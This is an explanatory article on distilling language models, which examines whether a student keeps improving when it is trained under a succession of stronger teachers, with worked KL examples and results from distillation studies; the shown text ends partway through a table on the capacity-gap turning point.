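# Distilling one student from a succession of stronger teachers: how far the gains go

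## What distillation is and what it means to change teachers

Knowledge distillation trains one machine-learning model, the student, to reproduce the behaviour of another, the teacher, which is usually larger and better at the task. Developers usually do this because a small student that has picked up most of a large teacher's skill runs faster and on cheaper hardware. Distillation normally ends when the student stops improving. A developer with a stronger teacher could instead switch to it at that point, continue training the same student, and later do the same again. How much the student would gain depends on what exactly it learns from a teacher.

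The name "distillation" comes from *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (Hinton, Vinyals and Dean, 2015), which credits Rich Caruana and his collaborators with an earlier version of the strategy. An image classifier assigns a probability to every category it covers. Given a photograph of a BMW, it gives "garbage truck" a very low probability, but one still many times higher than "carrot". A plain training label leaves out this information, so Hinton and colleagues trained the student on the teacher's probabilities, which they called soft targets.

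On MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, their large network made 67 test errors, and a smaller one that learned only from labels made 146. When the smaller network also had to match the large one's probabilities, it made 74. The recovery rate, which is the share of the initial teacher-student difference in score that distillation closes, was therefore 72 of 79 errors, or about 91 per cent. When they removed every 3 from the student's training images, it still misread only 133 of the 1,010 threes in the test set. That fell to 14 after they raised one internal setting that had come out too low, but they picked the new value on the test set itself, which makes the second figure look better than it should. Even the first is remarkable, because the student had never seen a 3 and could learn about 3s only from the small probability of "3" that the teacher gave to other digits.

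### From image labels to the next token

A language model does the same thing with a much longer list of categories, called tokens, which are words, pieces of words and punctuation marks. Given the text so far (the prefix), it computes a raw score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary, and the softmax function turns those scores into probabilities that add up to one. To generate text, a program draws a token according to these probabilities, adds it to the prefix and runs the model again. A rollout is a complete response that a model generates this way during training.

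Training adjusts a model's parameters, the numbers inside it, to reduce a measure of error called the loss. Pretraining does this on huge amounts of ordinary text, where the right answer at each position is the token that came next. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) and reinforcement learning (RL) usually follow. In SFT, developers collect prompts with good responses, and each update raises the probability the model gives to the tokens of those responses. In RL, the model generates its own responses, a person or program grades them, and each update makes well-graded responses more likely.

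RL is attractive because checking an output is typically easier than writing a good one, as van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026) point out in the textbook *Agentic Large Language Models*. But a grade carries little information. *On-Policy Distillation*, a 2025 post by the AI company Thinking Machines, gives the example of a student that answers "21" to an arithmetic problem. The grade shows that the answer is wrong, but not whether the mistake was in the order of operations or in the sums. A teacher model can supply a signal at every token instead of one grade at the end.

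### Two ways to measure the difference, and one token by hand

Write $q$ for the teacher's probabilities and $p$ for the student's, both at the same prefix $c$. The standard measure of how far apart they are is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL. It is zero when the two agree exactly, and it comes in two directions:

$$\text{forward KL} = \sum_a q(a \mid c)\,\log\frac{q(a \mid c)}{p(a \mid c)} \qquad\qquad \text{reverse KL} = \sum_a p(a \mid c)\,\log\frac{p(a \mid c)}{q(a \mid c)}$$

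The sum runs over every token $a$ in the vocabulary. Forward KL takes an average weighted by the teacher's probabilities, and reverse KL takes one weighted by the student's. A closely related quantity is the teacher advantage of a token, $\log q(a \mid c) - \log p(a \mid c)$, which is positive when the teacher gives the token more probability than the student does.

Suppose the prefix is "The capital of Australia is", and pretend the vocabulary has three tokens.

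| Next token | Student | Teacher | Teacher advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sydney | 0.6 | 0.2 | −1.10 |
| Canberra | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.85 |
| Melbourne | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 |

With natural logarithms, the reverse KL is 0.6 × 1.099 − 0.3 × 0.847 + 0 ≈ 0.405, and the forward KL is 0.7 × 0.847 − 0.2 × 1.099 + 0 ≈ 0.373. The reverse KL is the negative of the average teacher advantage over tokens sampled from the student. So a training method that rewards each token by its teacher advantage is also a method for lowering the reverse KL.

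The two numbers are close here, and both would be zero if the student could copy the teacher perfectly. When it can't, the choice between them matters. Song and Zheng (2026), in *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models*, give the example of a teacher distribution with two humps and a student that can only form one. Minimising forward KL stretches the student's hump across both of the teacher's, which puts a lot of probability in the empty middle. Minimising reverse KL places it on one hump and ignores the other. Agarwal, Vieillard and colleagues (2023) argue in *On-policy Distillation of Language Models* that forward KL can push a small student into producing text that is very unlikely under the teacher, while reverse KL gives safer but less varied text. They found that the better choice depended on the task.

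Many systems score only the one token the student draws instead of computing the whole sum. If the student draws "Sydney", the advantage of −1.10 lowers the logit for "Sydney" but doesn't indicate which token should replace it. Song and Zheng note that such an update raises the other logits in proportion to the probabilities the student already gave them. "Canberra" therefore rises three times as much as "Melbourne", because the student gave them probabilities of 0.3 and 0.1, and the teacher's preference for "Canberra" has no effect until the student happens to draw it. If the student had given "Canberra" a probability of one in a million, the update would barely have changed its logit.

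(RL researchers also use "advantage" for something else. In *When to Follow the Teacher* (2026) it means the gain in expected final reward from taking the teacher's token and then letting the student finish the response. The log-ratio in the table makes no prediction about how the response will turn out.)

### Who writes the text

Both formulas presuppose a prefix, and something has to produce it. In off-policy distillation the student learns from text the teacher wrote. The classic version is sequence-level distillation, which Kim and Rush (2016) introduced for machine translation in *Sequence-Level Knowledge Distillation*. The ideal loss compares the models on whole responses $y$ to an input $x$:

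$$L = -\sum_{y} q(y \mid x)\,\log p(y \mid x)$$

Nobody can compute this, because the sum covers every possible response. Kim and Rush replaced it with $-\log p(\hat{y} \mid x)$, where $\hat{y}$ is the most probable response found by searching the teacher's outputs. Their method is to train a teacher, have it translate the whole training set, and run ordinary supervised fine-tuning of the student on the translations.

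Training on only the teacher's top response worked in their two translation tasks, even though that response held just 1.3 and 2.3 per cent of the teacher's total probability. Their best student ran ten times faster than its teacher with little loss of quality. The method needs only text from the teacher, so it also works on commercial models whose probabilities are private. But it discards information. In the Australian example, the teacher's top token is "Canberra", so the loss is −log 0.3 ≈ 1.20, and the 0.2 that the teacher put on "Sydney" is ignored. Sampling many responses from the teacher instead of taking the top one would restore that information on average.

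In off-policy training, the student learns to continue prefixes the teacher wrote, but in use it has to continue its own, and more data of the same kind doesn't fix this mismatch. After one early mistake, the student is continuing text unlike any it trained on, which makes another mistake more likely. Song and Zheng cite a result from imitation learning (the study of copying an expert's actions) that the total error from small per-step mistakes grows, in the worst case, with the square of the sequence length. Thinking Machines likens off-policy distillation to learning chess by watching a grandmaster, who plays superb moves but in positions a novice seldom reaches.

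On-policy distillation has the student write the text and the teacher score each token of it. One round goes like this:

1. Give the current student a prompt and let it write a response.
2. Run the teacher over that response once, and read off the probabilities it gives at every prefix along the way.
3. Compute the divergence between teacher and student at each position and average over the response.
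4. Adjust the student's parameters to reduce that average, treating the text as fixed.
5. Discard the response and start again with the updated student.

The last step matters because the student keeps changing, so a response it wrote many updates ago is, strictly speaking, off-policy for the current student.

Agarwal and colleagues put both approaches into one formula, in which $D(y \mid x)$ is the average divergence along response $y$, $\mathbb{E}$ means an average, and $\lambda$ is the fraction of training text that the student writes:

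$$L = (1-\lambda)\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\,\sim\,\text{fixed data}}\big[D(y \mid x)\big] \;+\; \lambda\;\mathbb{E}_{x}\,\mathbb{E}_{y\,\sim\,p(\cdot \mid x)}\big[D(y \mid x)\big]$$

Setting $\lambda$ to 0 gives distillation on fixed text, and setting it to 1 gives the fully on-policy method. In the formula, who writes the text and which direction of KL to use are separate choices, although people often speak as if on-policy meant reverse KL. Thinking Machines does pair the two, but the basic on-policy loss in Agarwal and colleagues is forward KL on student-written text. They tested the approach on students of 77 million, 250 million and 800 million parameters with a 3-billion-parameter teacher. Averaged over the students, it improved on the starting student by 2.1 times as much as the usual distillation methods did on summarisation, 1.7 times as much on translation and 1.9 times as much on arithmetic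 word problems.

An example from Thinking Machines shows how this differs from grading answers. A 4-billion-parameter student treated a trick question about ice cubes in a frying pan as pure arithmetic and got it wrong. The 235-billion-parameter teacher's scores heavily penalised the tokens that began the misguided phrases. They barely penalised the wrong final answer, because it was entirely predictable from what the student had already written. RL would have penalised the response as a whole.

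By 2025 the method was being used in the later stages of training commercial models. Thinking Machines cites figures from the technical report on Qwen3, a family of Chinese open models. A student trained with off-policy distillation scored 55.0 per cent on AIME'24, a set of competition mathematics problems. Further training with RL raised its score to 67.6 per cent and took 17,920 GPU hours. Using on-policy distillation instead raised it to 74.4 per cent and took 1,800 GPU hours.

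Developers now tend to combine the methods. *Muse Glimmer 30B* (2026) describes a 30-billion-parameter model that Meta released in October 2026 and distilled from its much stronger model, Muse Spark. The student learned from Muse Spark's logged probabilities for the first 95 per cent of pretraining and from the true next tokens for the rest. Supervised fine-tuning, on-policy distillation and RL followed. The paper reports that including on-policy distillation between fine-tuning and RL consistently gave better results after RL than skipping it.

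### What a cascade is

A cascade trains one student under several teachers in turn, each stronger than the last:

1. Train the student under teacher 1 until it reaches a plateau, a stretch of training in which its score or its loss no longer improves.
2. Keep the student's parameters as they are and replace teacher 1 with a stronger teacher 2.
3. Train to the next plateau, bring in teacher 3, and go on until no stronger teacher is available or a new one adds nothing.

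The three-token example shows why changing teachers might restart progress. If the student has matched its teacher at (0.2, 0.7, 0.1), every teacher advantage is zero, and further training at this prefix changes nothing. A stronger teacher that gives "Canberra" 0.95, "Sydney" 0.02 and "Melbourne" 0.03 produces advantages of 0.31, −2.30 and −1.20. The reverse KL rises from zero to about 0.37, so training can change the student again. But a student can also stall while it is still far from its teacher, and then it isn't clear that a harder target will help.

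A cascade resembles an older idea but runs in the opposite direction. *Improved Knowledge Distillation via Teacher Assistant* (Mirzadeh, Farajtabar and colleagues, 2019; published at a conference in 2020) places networks of intermediate size between the teacher and the student, for example going from 10 layers to 6 to 4 to 2. This addresses the teacher-student gap, a difference in size, skill or style large enough to make the teacher's supervision hard to use. *A Statistical Perspective on Knowledge Distillation* (Fang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) gives the general pattern as $T^{(0)} \to S^{(1)} \to S^{(2)} \to \cdots$, where each stage's student becomes the next stage's teacher.

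In that chain, each model is smaller than the one before, and the final student learns from only one teacher, the weakest. In a cascade, the student stays the same size, keeps what it has learned and trains with each teacher in turn, ending with the strongest. The success of chains is evidence that a smaller gap between teacher and student makes teaching easier, but it doesn't show that a student that has finished training with one teacher can improve by learning from a better one.

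The closest published method to a cascade is progressive distillation, in which a fixed student learns from teachers in order of increasing strength. In *Curriculum Learning-Guided Progressive Distillation in Large Language Models*, Cao, Zeng and colleagues (2026) train a student of 0.5 billion parameters with teachers of 1.5, 3 and 7 billion. Each teacher covers one slice of the training data, and the student moves to the next teacher when that slice runs out, even if it is still improving. No published experiment appears to train one student to a plateau under each of three or more successively larger teachers, so most of the evidence about cascades comes from partial versions like this one.

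### What "stronger" can mean

Experiments also differ in what makes one teacher stronger than another, which affects what they can show. Often the stronger teacher is larger, as in the series that Cao and colleagues use. It can also be one that has trained on more data. Cao and colleagues mention earlier work that used successive checkpoints (saved copies) of a single teacher as its sequence of teachers. Song and Zheng describe a study of pretraining in which the teacher's prediction error on held-out text stood in for both size and data, at least within one family of models.

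A stronger teacher may also be the same size as a weaker one but have had more reinforcement learning (RL). *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Direct On-Policy Distillation* (2026) uses such a pair, one model before and after RL. (Its title refers to the reverse arrangement, in which a strong model trains under a weaker one and surpasses it.) The Muse Glimmer team applied a similar ordering when it collected example responses from Muse Spark's RL runs, favouring those from later checkpoints. A lab with no bigger model can create a stronger teacher by training a copy of the current student further.

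A smaller model can be the better teacher. When Thinking Machines repeated the Qwen3 result with an 8-billion-parameter student, it found that the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, with its post-training complete, was a slightly better teacher than the 32-billion-parameter one, so it used the smaller model. A student of the same design as its teacher can in principle match it exactly, because it could have the same parameters. A student a quarter of its teacher's size may not be able to, so if its score levels off below the teacher's, the cause may be the student's limited capacity.

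## Why a student stops improving under one teacher

A student's score can level off for several reasons, and whether a new teacher can help depends on the reason. The student may have limited capacity. It may have matched its teacher, in which case a stronger one gives it something new to learn. Progress can also stop while the teacher is still far ahead, because the teacher's feedback no longer moves the student in a useful direction. Or the student may write text unlike anything the teacher would write, which makes the teacher's scores unreliable. A stronger teacher may score that text no more reliably.

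Training curves are noisy, so deciding when a plateau has begun requires a rule. Zheng, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *RELAY*, average the loss over 20 training steps and compare it with the average over the previous 20. They treat progress as over when the drop stays below 5 per cent for five steps in a row. They tuned this rule on one small model answering medical questions and reused it unchanged in three other settings. It triggered between steps 122 and 171 in all four.

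The rule detects when the loss goes flat but cannot tell why it did. In the medical run, a 1.7-billion-parameter student learned from RL and distillation together. Its teacher was a frozen copy of the student from the start of training that could also read the grading criteria for each question. The KL between them fell from 0.55 to 0.18 by step 150 and then stayed there. At about that time the teacher scored 90.5 and the student 40.4. The student never saw the criteria, so it could hardly have matched the teacher, but the example shows that the loss can go flat while the student is still far behind.

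### When the student has caught up

*On-Policy Distillation Teaches New Skills but Not New Knowledge* (2026) used artificial tasks in which the teacher had either a skill or a set of facts that the students lacked. The students caught up on the skill but not on the facts. On the skill tasks, the share of exactly right responses rose from near zero to above 95 per cent in all four student models, and the reverse KL fell towards zero. A stronger teacher could then open a new gap, as in the Canberra example.

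When the teacher had the facts, the student's accuracy never rose above about 30 per cent, and the KL levelled off above zero. Most of the remaining loss came from positions where the answer depended on a fact the student lacked. There the teacher put most of its probability on the right digits, while the student spread its probability over several candidates. A stronger teacher with the same facts would probably not take the student any further. The student's ability may also limit the gains. In *Solving Without Stopping* (2026), distillation mainly helped students with problems they could already solve in some of many attempts.

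The loss can also stay above zero when there is little left that is worth learning. Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Cornerstones or Stumbling Blocks?*, distilled a 4-billion-parameter student from a 30-billion-parameter teacher and found that 18 per cent of the tokens in the median response had a high loss both before and after training. Only 100 vocabulary entries accounted for about 60 per cent of the total KL. Most were mathematical formatting, whitespace, digits, and words such as "So" and "Wait". Knock-out experiments suggested that these tokens contributed almost nothing to the student's reasoning, which is surprising for digits, since one wrong digit can ruin an answer. A flat, non-zero loss is no cause for concern if the student scores about as well as its teacher but lays out its work differently.

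### Vanishing learning signals

A plateau matters more when the teacher is still well ahead. *Why On-Policy Distillation Sometimes Fails* (Zhao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) compared seven student-teacher pairs on programming and mathematics. Two of the teachers, called self-RL teachers, were copies of the student that had gone through further RL. The other five were larger than their students. Each run lasted 200 updates, with 64 prompts per update and one response per prompt. The loss was reverse KL over the student's 16 most likely tokens. Accuracy was the average over three benchmarks for each subject.

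| Student | Teacher | Loss at start | Lowest loss | Accuracy gain (points) | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B (code) | Qwen3-4B-RL-Code (self-RL) | 0.120 | 0.001 | 7.70 | 77.4% |
| Qwen3-4B (code) | Qwen3-14B | 0.136 | 0.081 | 0.75 | 13.0% |
| Qwen3-1.7B (maths) | Qwen3-4B-RL-Math | 0.263 | 0.092 | 22.83 | 47.5% |
| Qwen3-1.7B (maths) | Qwen3-4B | 0.099 | 0.069 | 2.07 | 14.3% |
| R1-Distill-1.5B (maths) | JustRL-1.5B (self-RL) | 0.455 | 0.017 | 12.03 | 70.7% |
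| R1-Distill-1.5B (maths) | Skywork-7B | 0.210 | 0.131 | 6.27 | 20.2% |
| R1-Distill-1.5B (maths) | R1-Distill-7B | 0.136 | 0.089 | 2.80 | 15.6% |

With the self-RL teachers, the loss kept falling and ended 96.2 per cent lower on average. With the larger teachers, it stopped falling early, then stayed flat in the programming run and rose again in the mathematics runs, ending only 25.1 per cent lower on average. The students' accuracy levelled off at the same time, with more than half of the gap remaining in every case.

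A student can gain a lot from a teacher even if it plateaus early. The student of Qwen3-4B-RL-Math plateaued too, but it gained 22.83 points, more than any other student in the table. Its teacher was so far ahead that closing less than half of the gap produced a larger gain than closing three quarters of a small gap.

To work out what was stalling, Zhao and colleagues described training as a continuous process, which is roughly accurate when each update is tiny. Each update follows a gradient, which gives the direction and strength of the change to every parameter that would lower the loss fastest. If $L$ is the remaining loss and $g$ is the gradient on the text that the student currently writes, then the loss changes over training time $t$ as

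$$\frac{dL}{dt} = -2\mu(1+\alpha)\,L, \qquad \mu = \frac{\lVert g\rVert^2}{2L}$$

Here $\mu$, the learning signal, is the strength of the gradient relative to the remaining loss. The other term, $\alpha$, accounts for how a change in the parameters affects what the student writes next, which the usual on-policy update ignores because it treats the text as fixed. If $\alpha$ is positive, the new text lowers the loss further. If it is −1 or less, the new text cancels all the progress. So a plateau must come from a weak signal or from changes in the text that raise the loss.

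They estimated the signal from the training logs. With Qwen3-14B as the teacher, it fell by a factor of 12 after about 15 updates, when 98.8 per cent of the loss remained. In the two mathematics runs they examined with larger teachers, it fell by factors of nine and ten after 30 updates, when 86.5 per cent of the loss remained. With the self-RL programming teacher, it fell by a factor of 6.7, but by then only 12.6 per cent of the loss remained. With JustRL-1.5B, the signal only halved.

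Drifting text explains much less. For Qwen3-14B, the factor $1+\alpha$ was positive at 19 of 20 checkpoints, so the drift wasn't cancelling progress there. The factor was positive at 12 and 13 of 20 checkpoints in the two mathematics runs that stalled, but also at only 13 of 20 in the successful JustRL run, so it doesn't distinguish successful runs from stalled ones.

The evidence for a collapsing signal also has a weakness, because the logged estimate squares a noisy gradient and so partly measures noise. A cleaner estimate of the gradient also declined in the mathematics runs, but it stayed roughly level after step 20 with Qwen3-14B. Even where the gradient is weak, the reason for that still has to be explained.

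Zhao and colleagues suspect that distillation makes only small, local changes, which are enough to reach a nearby teacher but not a distant one. In their runs, 200 updates changed the student's parameters by 0.025 to 0.098 per cent. The student's internal representations before and after distillation scored at least 0.985 at every layer on a similarity index where 1 means the same up to rotation and scaling. The two self-RL teachers in the table were only 0.03 and 0.5 per cent away from their students. Zhao and colleagues also prove that, under certain mathematical conditions, distillation from a close enough teacher with the same parameter layout reduces the loss to a small remainder.

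That explanation fits the table, but others would too. The student's parameters changed by 0.063 per cent under Qwen3-14B, where it stalled, and by only 0.032 per cent under its self-RL teacher, where it succeeded, so the size of the change isn't what matters. The direction may matter, but nobody has tested that. All the runs used the same low learning rate, which may partly explain why the parameters changed so little. The self-RL teachers differ from the others in both their size and their closeness to the student. The study has no teacher that is the student's size but starts far from it, which would help to separate the two effects.

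Some obvious fixes did not end the stall. Using the whole vocabulary instead of 16 tokens, or eight responses per prompt instead of one, changed little. Supervised fine-tuning on the teacher's responses before distillation didn't help either. The final accuracies were 40.2 and 22.6 per cent with it, against 42.7 and 22.7 per cent without it. Li, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*, did get a clear improvement from fine-tuning first, but their student was a base model with no post-training, so it had more to gain from learning the teacher's style.

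### Feedback that no longer separates the options

A teacher can disagree with a student and still barely change it. Suppose the student gives three tokens probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, while the teacher gives them 0.44, 0.22 and 0.07 and puts the remaining 0.26 or so on a fourth token that the student almost never draws. The teacher advantage of each of the student's tokens is about −0.3. Training discourages all three equally, and since the probabilities have to add up to one, the average update cancels out and the KL stays at about 0.3.

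In *Not All Disagreement Is Learnable*, Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026) compared the teacher's and student's probabilities on a fixed set of student-written prefixes before and after training. Because the text was the same both times, any fall in KL came from the student's learning. They called disagreement learnable when the teacher put most of its probability on tokens already among the student's likeliest, and incompatible when it didn't. Learnable disagreement predicted improvement about twice as strongly as incompatible disagreement. Students trained on only the 5 per cent of tokens with the most learnable disagreement often matched or beat students trained on all tokens.

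In long responses, the teacher's useful feedback tends to come early. Liu, Zhuang and colleagues (2026) call its later loss "local teachability collapse" in *Prefix Teach, Suffix Fade*. They distilled a 1.7-billion-parameter student from a 30-billion-parameter teacher, collected responses to 500 training problems and divided each response into 20 equal segments. Near the end of the responses, the average teacher advantage was still about −0.3, so the two models had not converged. But the advantage varied substantially less from token to token, so the teacher's feedback was similarly negative for nearly every token.

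The spread depends on which tokens the student sampled, so they also used a measure that doesn't. At each prefix, they took the student's four most likely tokens and computed the margin between the teacher's highest and second-highest log-probability among them. A large margin means the teacher gives one of these tokens a much higher probability than the other three, though that token may already be the student's top choice. They averaged the margin over sentences, ran a statistical test for a sudden drop, and stopped the teacher's supervision after the drop. The test clearly favoured a drop in 79 per cent of responses, and the median cut-off came only 13 per cent of the way through.

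| Training of the 1.7B student | Average score on five maths benchmarks |
|---|---|
| None | 24.9% |
| Supervision of the whole response | 36.8% |
| Cut-offs shuffled between responses | 38.0% |
| Best fixed cut-off (4,096 tokens) | 39.4% |
| Cut-off at each response's own drop | 40.1% |
| Teacher's own score | 62.2% |

Cutting off the teacher's feedback partway through each response discarded a large part of it, yet raised the average from 51.6 to 53.9 per cent for a 4-billion-parameter student and from 53.1 to 55.2 per cent for an 8-billion one. Most of the gain seems to come from stopping early rather than from fitting the cut-off to each response, since a single well-chosen cut-off did almost as well. The student still finished 22 points behind its teacher, so flat feedback late in the response can't be the main reason it fell short.

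### Supervision decay over long responses

The teacher may also be a worse judge late in a response. In *Your Teacher Can't Help You Here*, Liu, Lou and colleagues (2026) had a 32-billion-parameter teacher finish competition problems that a 1.5-billion-parameter student had started. The teacher reached the right answer less often the more the student had written. In their fitted curves, it succeeded about 67 per cent of the time after 2,000 student tokens and about 48 per cent after 14,000. With a distilled student, the figures were about 66 and 31 per cent, so distillation had made the student's long responses harder for the teacher to complete correctly.

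A drop like this could occur because long responses tend to come from hard problems, or because a long argument that has already gone wrong may be impossible to save. Li and colleagues controlled for the first by picking student responses longer than 16,000 tokens and cutting each one at several points, so the problems were the same at every length. The teacher's lead in accuracy over the student's own continuation still fell from 37 percentage points after 1,000 tokens to 2 after 16,000. The second explanation is harder to exclude, but Liu, Lou and colleagues found that the teacher was much more confident about its next token when it continued its own text than when it continued the student's, so the student's text does seem to contribute to the drop.

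They also worked out how a teacher's low confidence affects training. If the teacher spreads its probability almost evenly, every option gets about the same log-probability, so the teacher advantage depends almost entirely on the student's own probabilities. They argue that the student then reinforces its existing habits. But under the formula, a token's advantage is higher when the student gives it a lower probability, which suggests that training would push the student towards an even spread too. This fits what Li and colleagues saw when they allowed responses of up to 15,000 tokens. The student's entropy, which measures how widely it spreads its probability over tokens, rose first at the ends of responses and then at earlier and earlier positions as training went on.

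Final scores varied little with the token limit. In the 1.5-billion-parameter experiments, average accuracy over three years of AIME was about 36 per cent with a limit of 3,000 tokens, 37 per cent with limits of 9,000 and 16,000, and 35 per cent with 39,000. Each year has only 30 problems, so these differences could be noise.

Stronger support comes from Liu, Lou and colleagues, who tried to fix the problem by adding a reward for tokens that leave the teacher more confident at the next position. The reward keeps the student's text closer to what the teacher can judge. It raised accuracy on AIME 2026 from 30.0 to 34.9 per cent at 39,000 tokens, but lowered it from 32.9 to 27.5 per cent at 3,000 tokens, where the teacher should still be reliable.

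### Training past the plateau

A student often gets worse if training continues after it stops improving, so a cascade that trains "until the student stops improving" can be harmful. In *Bootstrapped On-Policy Distillation*, Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-4B for 200 steps under a frozen copy of itself. The frozen copy could read the reference solution to each problem, but the student had to answer without it. The student's mean accuracy on three mathematics competitions was about 18 per cent before training, reached 22.22 per cent at step 140, and fell to 9.07 per cent at step 200.

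The KL divergence between student and teacher rose from 0.07 to 0.70 during training, which was meant to reduce it. Wu and colleagues attribute the rise to changes in the text the student was writing. The student's entropy soon stopped rising on prefixes written by the original model, but it kept rising on prefixes written by the current student. So the student was producing text on which the frozen teacher, which could see a reference solution that the student couldn't, gave increasingly misleading guidance. They stopped training at step 100 and used that model, without the reference solution, to teach a fresh copy of the original model. The new student ended up better than its teacher, but repeating the procedure was much less successful.

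The reference solution may have made this collapse unusually bad, but ordinary teachers can cause a milder one. When Liu, Lou and colleagues distilled Qwen3-1.7B from Qwen3-32B, the student improved at first and then gradually got worse.

Zheng and colleagues measured more directly how much keeping a teacher for too long holds a student back. They took one student at step 200 and continued its training in four ways, with RL running throughout. By steps 360 to 390, the student had gained 5.06 points with the teacher removed, 4.11 with its influence weakened, 3.76 with it replaced by a copy of the current student, and 2.88 with it unchanged. By then, the direction in which the teacher pushed the parameters had almost nothing in common with the direction that raised the reward. This was one training run of one small model, but it suggests that a new teacher should also have to beat having no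 teacher.

### Telling the plateaus apart

The loss and the score gap help to identify the cause of a plateau. Li and colleagues add two more measurements, the overlap ratio and the entropy gap. The overlap ratio is the share of the student's $k$ most likely tokens that are also among the teacher's $k$ most likely, averaged over positions. The entropy gap is the absolute difference between the two models' entropies on the same text.

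In the Canberra example, the student and the teacher have the same two likeliest tokens, so the overlap at $k=2$ is 100 per cent even though they rank the two in opposite order. Their entropies are 0.90 and 0.80, a gap of 0.10. A high overlap therefore shows that the teacher's likeliest tokens are also among the student's, but not that the student has learned to rank them as the teacher does.

Li and colleagues followed these measures for R1-Distill-1.5B under two of the teachers that Zhao and colleagues used. Under JustRL-1.5B, the student closed more than 80 per cent of the score gap, the overlap rose steadily and the entropy gap narrowed. Under R1-Distill-7B, a slightly stronger teacher, the student gained nothing and both measures stagnated. These results and the other studies suggest the following guide. Its last column is an inference, since no published experiment has classified plateaus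 this way and then changed the teacher.

| Cause | Loss | Score gap | Overlap | Entropy | A stronger teacher would probably |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Student has matched the teacher | Near zero | Mostly closed | High, after a steady rise | Gap has narrowed | Restart progress |
| Signal has faded | Flat, well above zero | Mostly open | Flat from early on | Gap persists | Stall too, unless it is close to the student |
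| Teacher is scoring unfamiliar text | Flat or rising | Open, sometimes widening | Falling | Student's rises, often from the ends of responses | Help little until the student's text changes |

Whether the overlap rises or falls is more informative than its level. In the run that collapsed, Wu and colleagues measured an overlap of 89.3 per cent at step 20, higher than the 86.4 per cent at the same point in their successful run. By step 100 it had fallen to 82.7 per cent, while in the successful run it had risen to 90.1 per cent. Accuracy in the collapsing run didn't peak until step 140, so the drop in overlap was measurable at least 40 steps before accuracy began to fall.

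The loss is the least reliable of the four on its own. In another experiment, on following instructions, Zhao and colleagues distilled R1-Distill-1.5B from R1-Distill-7B. The loss fell from 0.78 to 0.11, but the student's score also fell, from 31.0 to 27.4 per cent, well below the teacher's 47.7. Their loss covered only the student's 16 most likely tokens. Zheng and colleagues used a loss that covered only the teacher's 64 most likely tokens. In the medical run, that loss fell by two thirds, but the overlap between the two models' top 64 tokens rose only from 40 to 44 per cent, and their most likely tokens still differed at 56 per cent of positions.

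## When a stronger teacher makes a worse student

When a student has stopped improving, switching to the strongest teacher available is often a mistake. When researchers keep the student fixed and try better and better teachers, the student's final quality tends to rise, level off and then fall. This is called the capacity gap, though style and training history contribute to it as well as size.

The teacher's competence and the student's ability to model the teacher's output together explain the shape. A stronger teacher usually gives better supervision because it gets more answers right, but its output is usually harder for the student to model. At some point this difficulty outweighs the benefit of better supervision. A cascade can keep producing gains only if that point shifts to stronger teachers as the student improves.

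### Competence against imitability

Cao and colleagues measured both quantities on GSM8K, a standard set of school-level maths word problems, with the 0.5B student and the 1.5B, 3B and 7B teachers from their work on progressive distillation. For each teacher, they trained one student on the easiest fifth of the training problems and another on the hardest fifth, then gave all six students the full GSM8K test. They measured competence as the teacher's accuracy on the fifth in question, and how well the student can model the teacher as the student's average loss, −log p per token, on solutions the teacher had written.

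| Training problems | Teacher | Teacher's accuracy | Student's loss on teacher's text | Student's test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easiest fifth | 1.5B | 0.855 | 0.229 | 0.418 |
| Easiest fifth | 3B | 0.928 | 0.230 | **0.440** |
| Easiest fifth | 7B | 0.967 | 0.235 | 0.432 |
| Hardest fifth | 1.5B | 0.611 | 0.373 | 0.394 |
| Hardest fifth | 3B | 0.823 | 0.352 | 0.420 |
| Hardest fifth | 7B | 0.906 | 0.340 | **0.424** |

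On the easy problems, even the weakest teacher is right 85 per cent of the time, so a more accurate teacher helps little, and the 3B teacher produced the best student. The 7B teacher produced the best student on the hard problems, where the 1.5B teacher is wrong 39 per cent of the time. Cao and colleagues conclude that strong teachers should be used for hard problems.

The differences behind that conclusion are small. The GSM8K test has 1,319 problems, so the 3B teacher's lead on the easy fifth is about 11 problems, and the 7B teacher's lead on the hard fifth is about five. Chance alone can change a score like this by a percentage point or more. The 1.5B teacher's students trail by more than two percentage points on both fifths, and that gap looks more reliable.

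The hard problems also don't test the trade-off, because there the 7B teacher is both the most accurate and the easiest to model. Weaker models probably write muddled solutions to hard problems, which are difficult to predict. The loss is an imperfect measure of the gap because it also depends on how varied the teacher's text is. In the earlier Canberra example, the student's average loss on tokens drawn from the teacher is 1.17, but 0.80 of that is the teacher's own entropy, and only 0.37 is the forward KL between the two models.

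### A formula for the turning point

Stronger evidence comes from pretraining, where researchers can train many models from scratch and control their size and data. Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Scaling Laws*, trained students and teachers of 143 million to 12.6 billion parameters on up to 512 billion tokens. Their students learned only from the teacher's probabilities, without the true next tokens. They measured quality by the average loss on held-out text and fitted this formula:

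$$L_S = L_T + \frac{1}{L_T^{\,c_0}}\left(1+\Big(\frac{L_T}{d_1\,\tilde L_S}\Big)^{1/f_1}\right)^{-c_1 f_1}\left(\frac{A}{N_S^{\,\alpha}}+\frac{B}{D_S^{\,\beta}}\right)^{\gamma}$$

Here $L_S$ is the student's loss, $L_T$ the teacher's loss, $N_S$ the student's parameter count and $D_S$ the number of tokens it distils on. $\tilde L_S$ is the loss the same student would reach by ordinary pretraining on the same amount of text, and the remaining letters are fitted constants.

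The first term is the loss of a student that copies its teacher perfectly, and the rest is the extra loss from copying imperfectly. The last bracket shrinks as the student gets bigger or trains for longer. The other two factors grow as the teacher gets better, that is, as $L_T$ falls. Near the point where $L_T/\tilde L_S$ equals $d_1$, the middle factor changes how fast the extra loss grows, so the teacher's strength relative to the student's matters as well as its absolute strength.

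A simplified version with invented numbers shows why this produces a turning point. If we leave out the middle factor, set $c_0$ to 1 and write $K$ for the last bracket, then $L_S = L_T + K/L_T$.

| Teacher's loss | Loss of a small student ($K=4$) | Loss of a larger student ($K=2.25$) |
|---|---|---|
| 3.0 | 4.33 | 3.75 |
| 2.0 | 4.00 | 3.13 |
| 1.5 | 4.17 | 3.00 |

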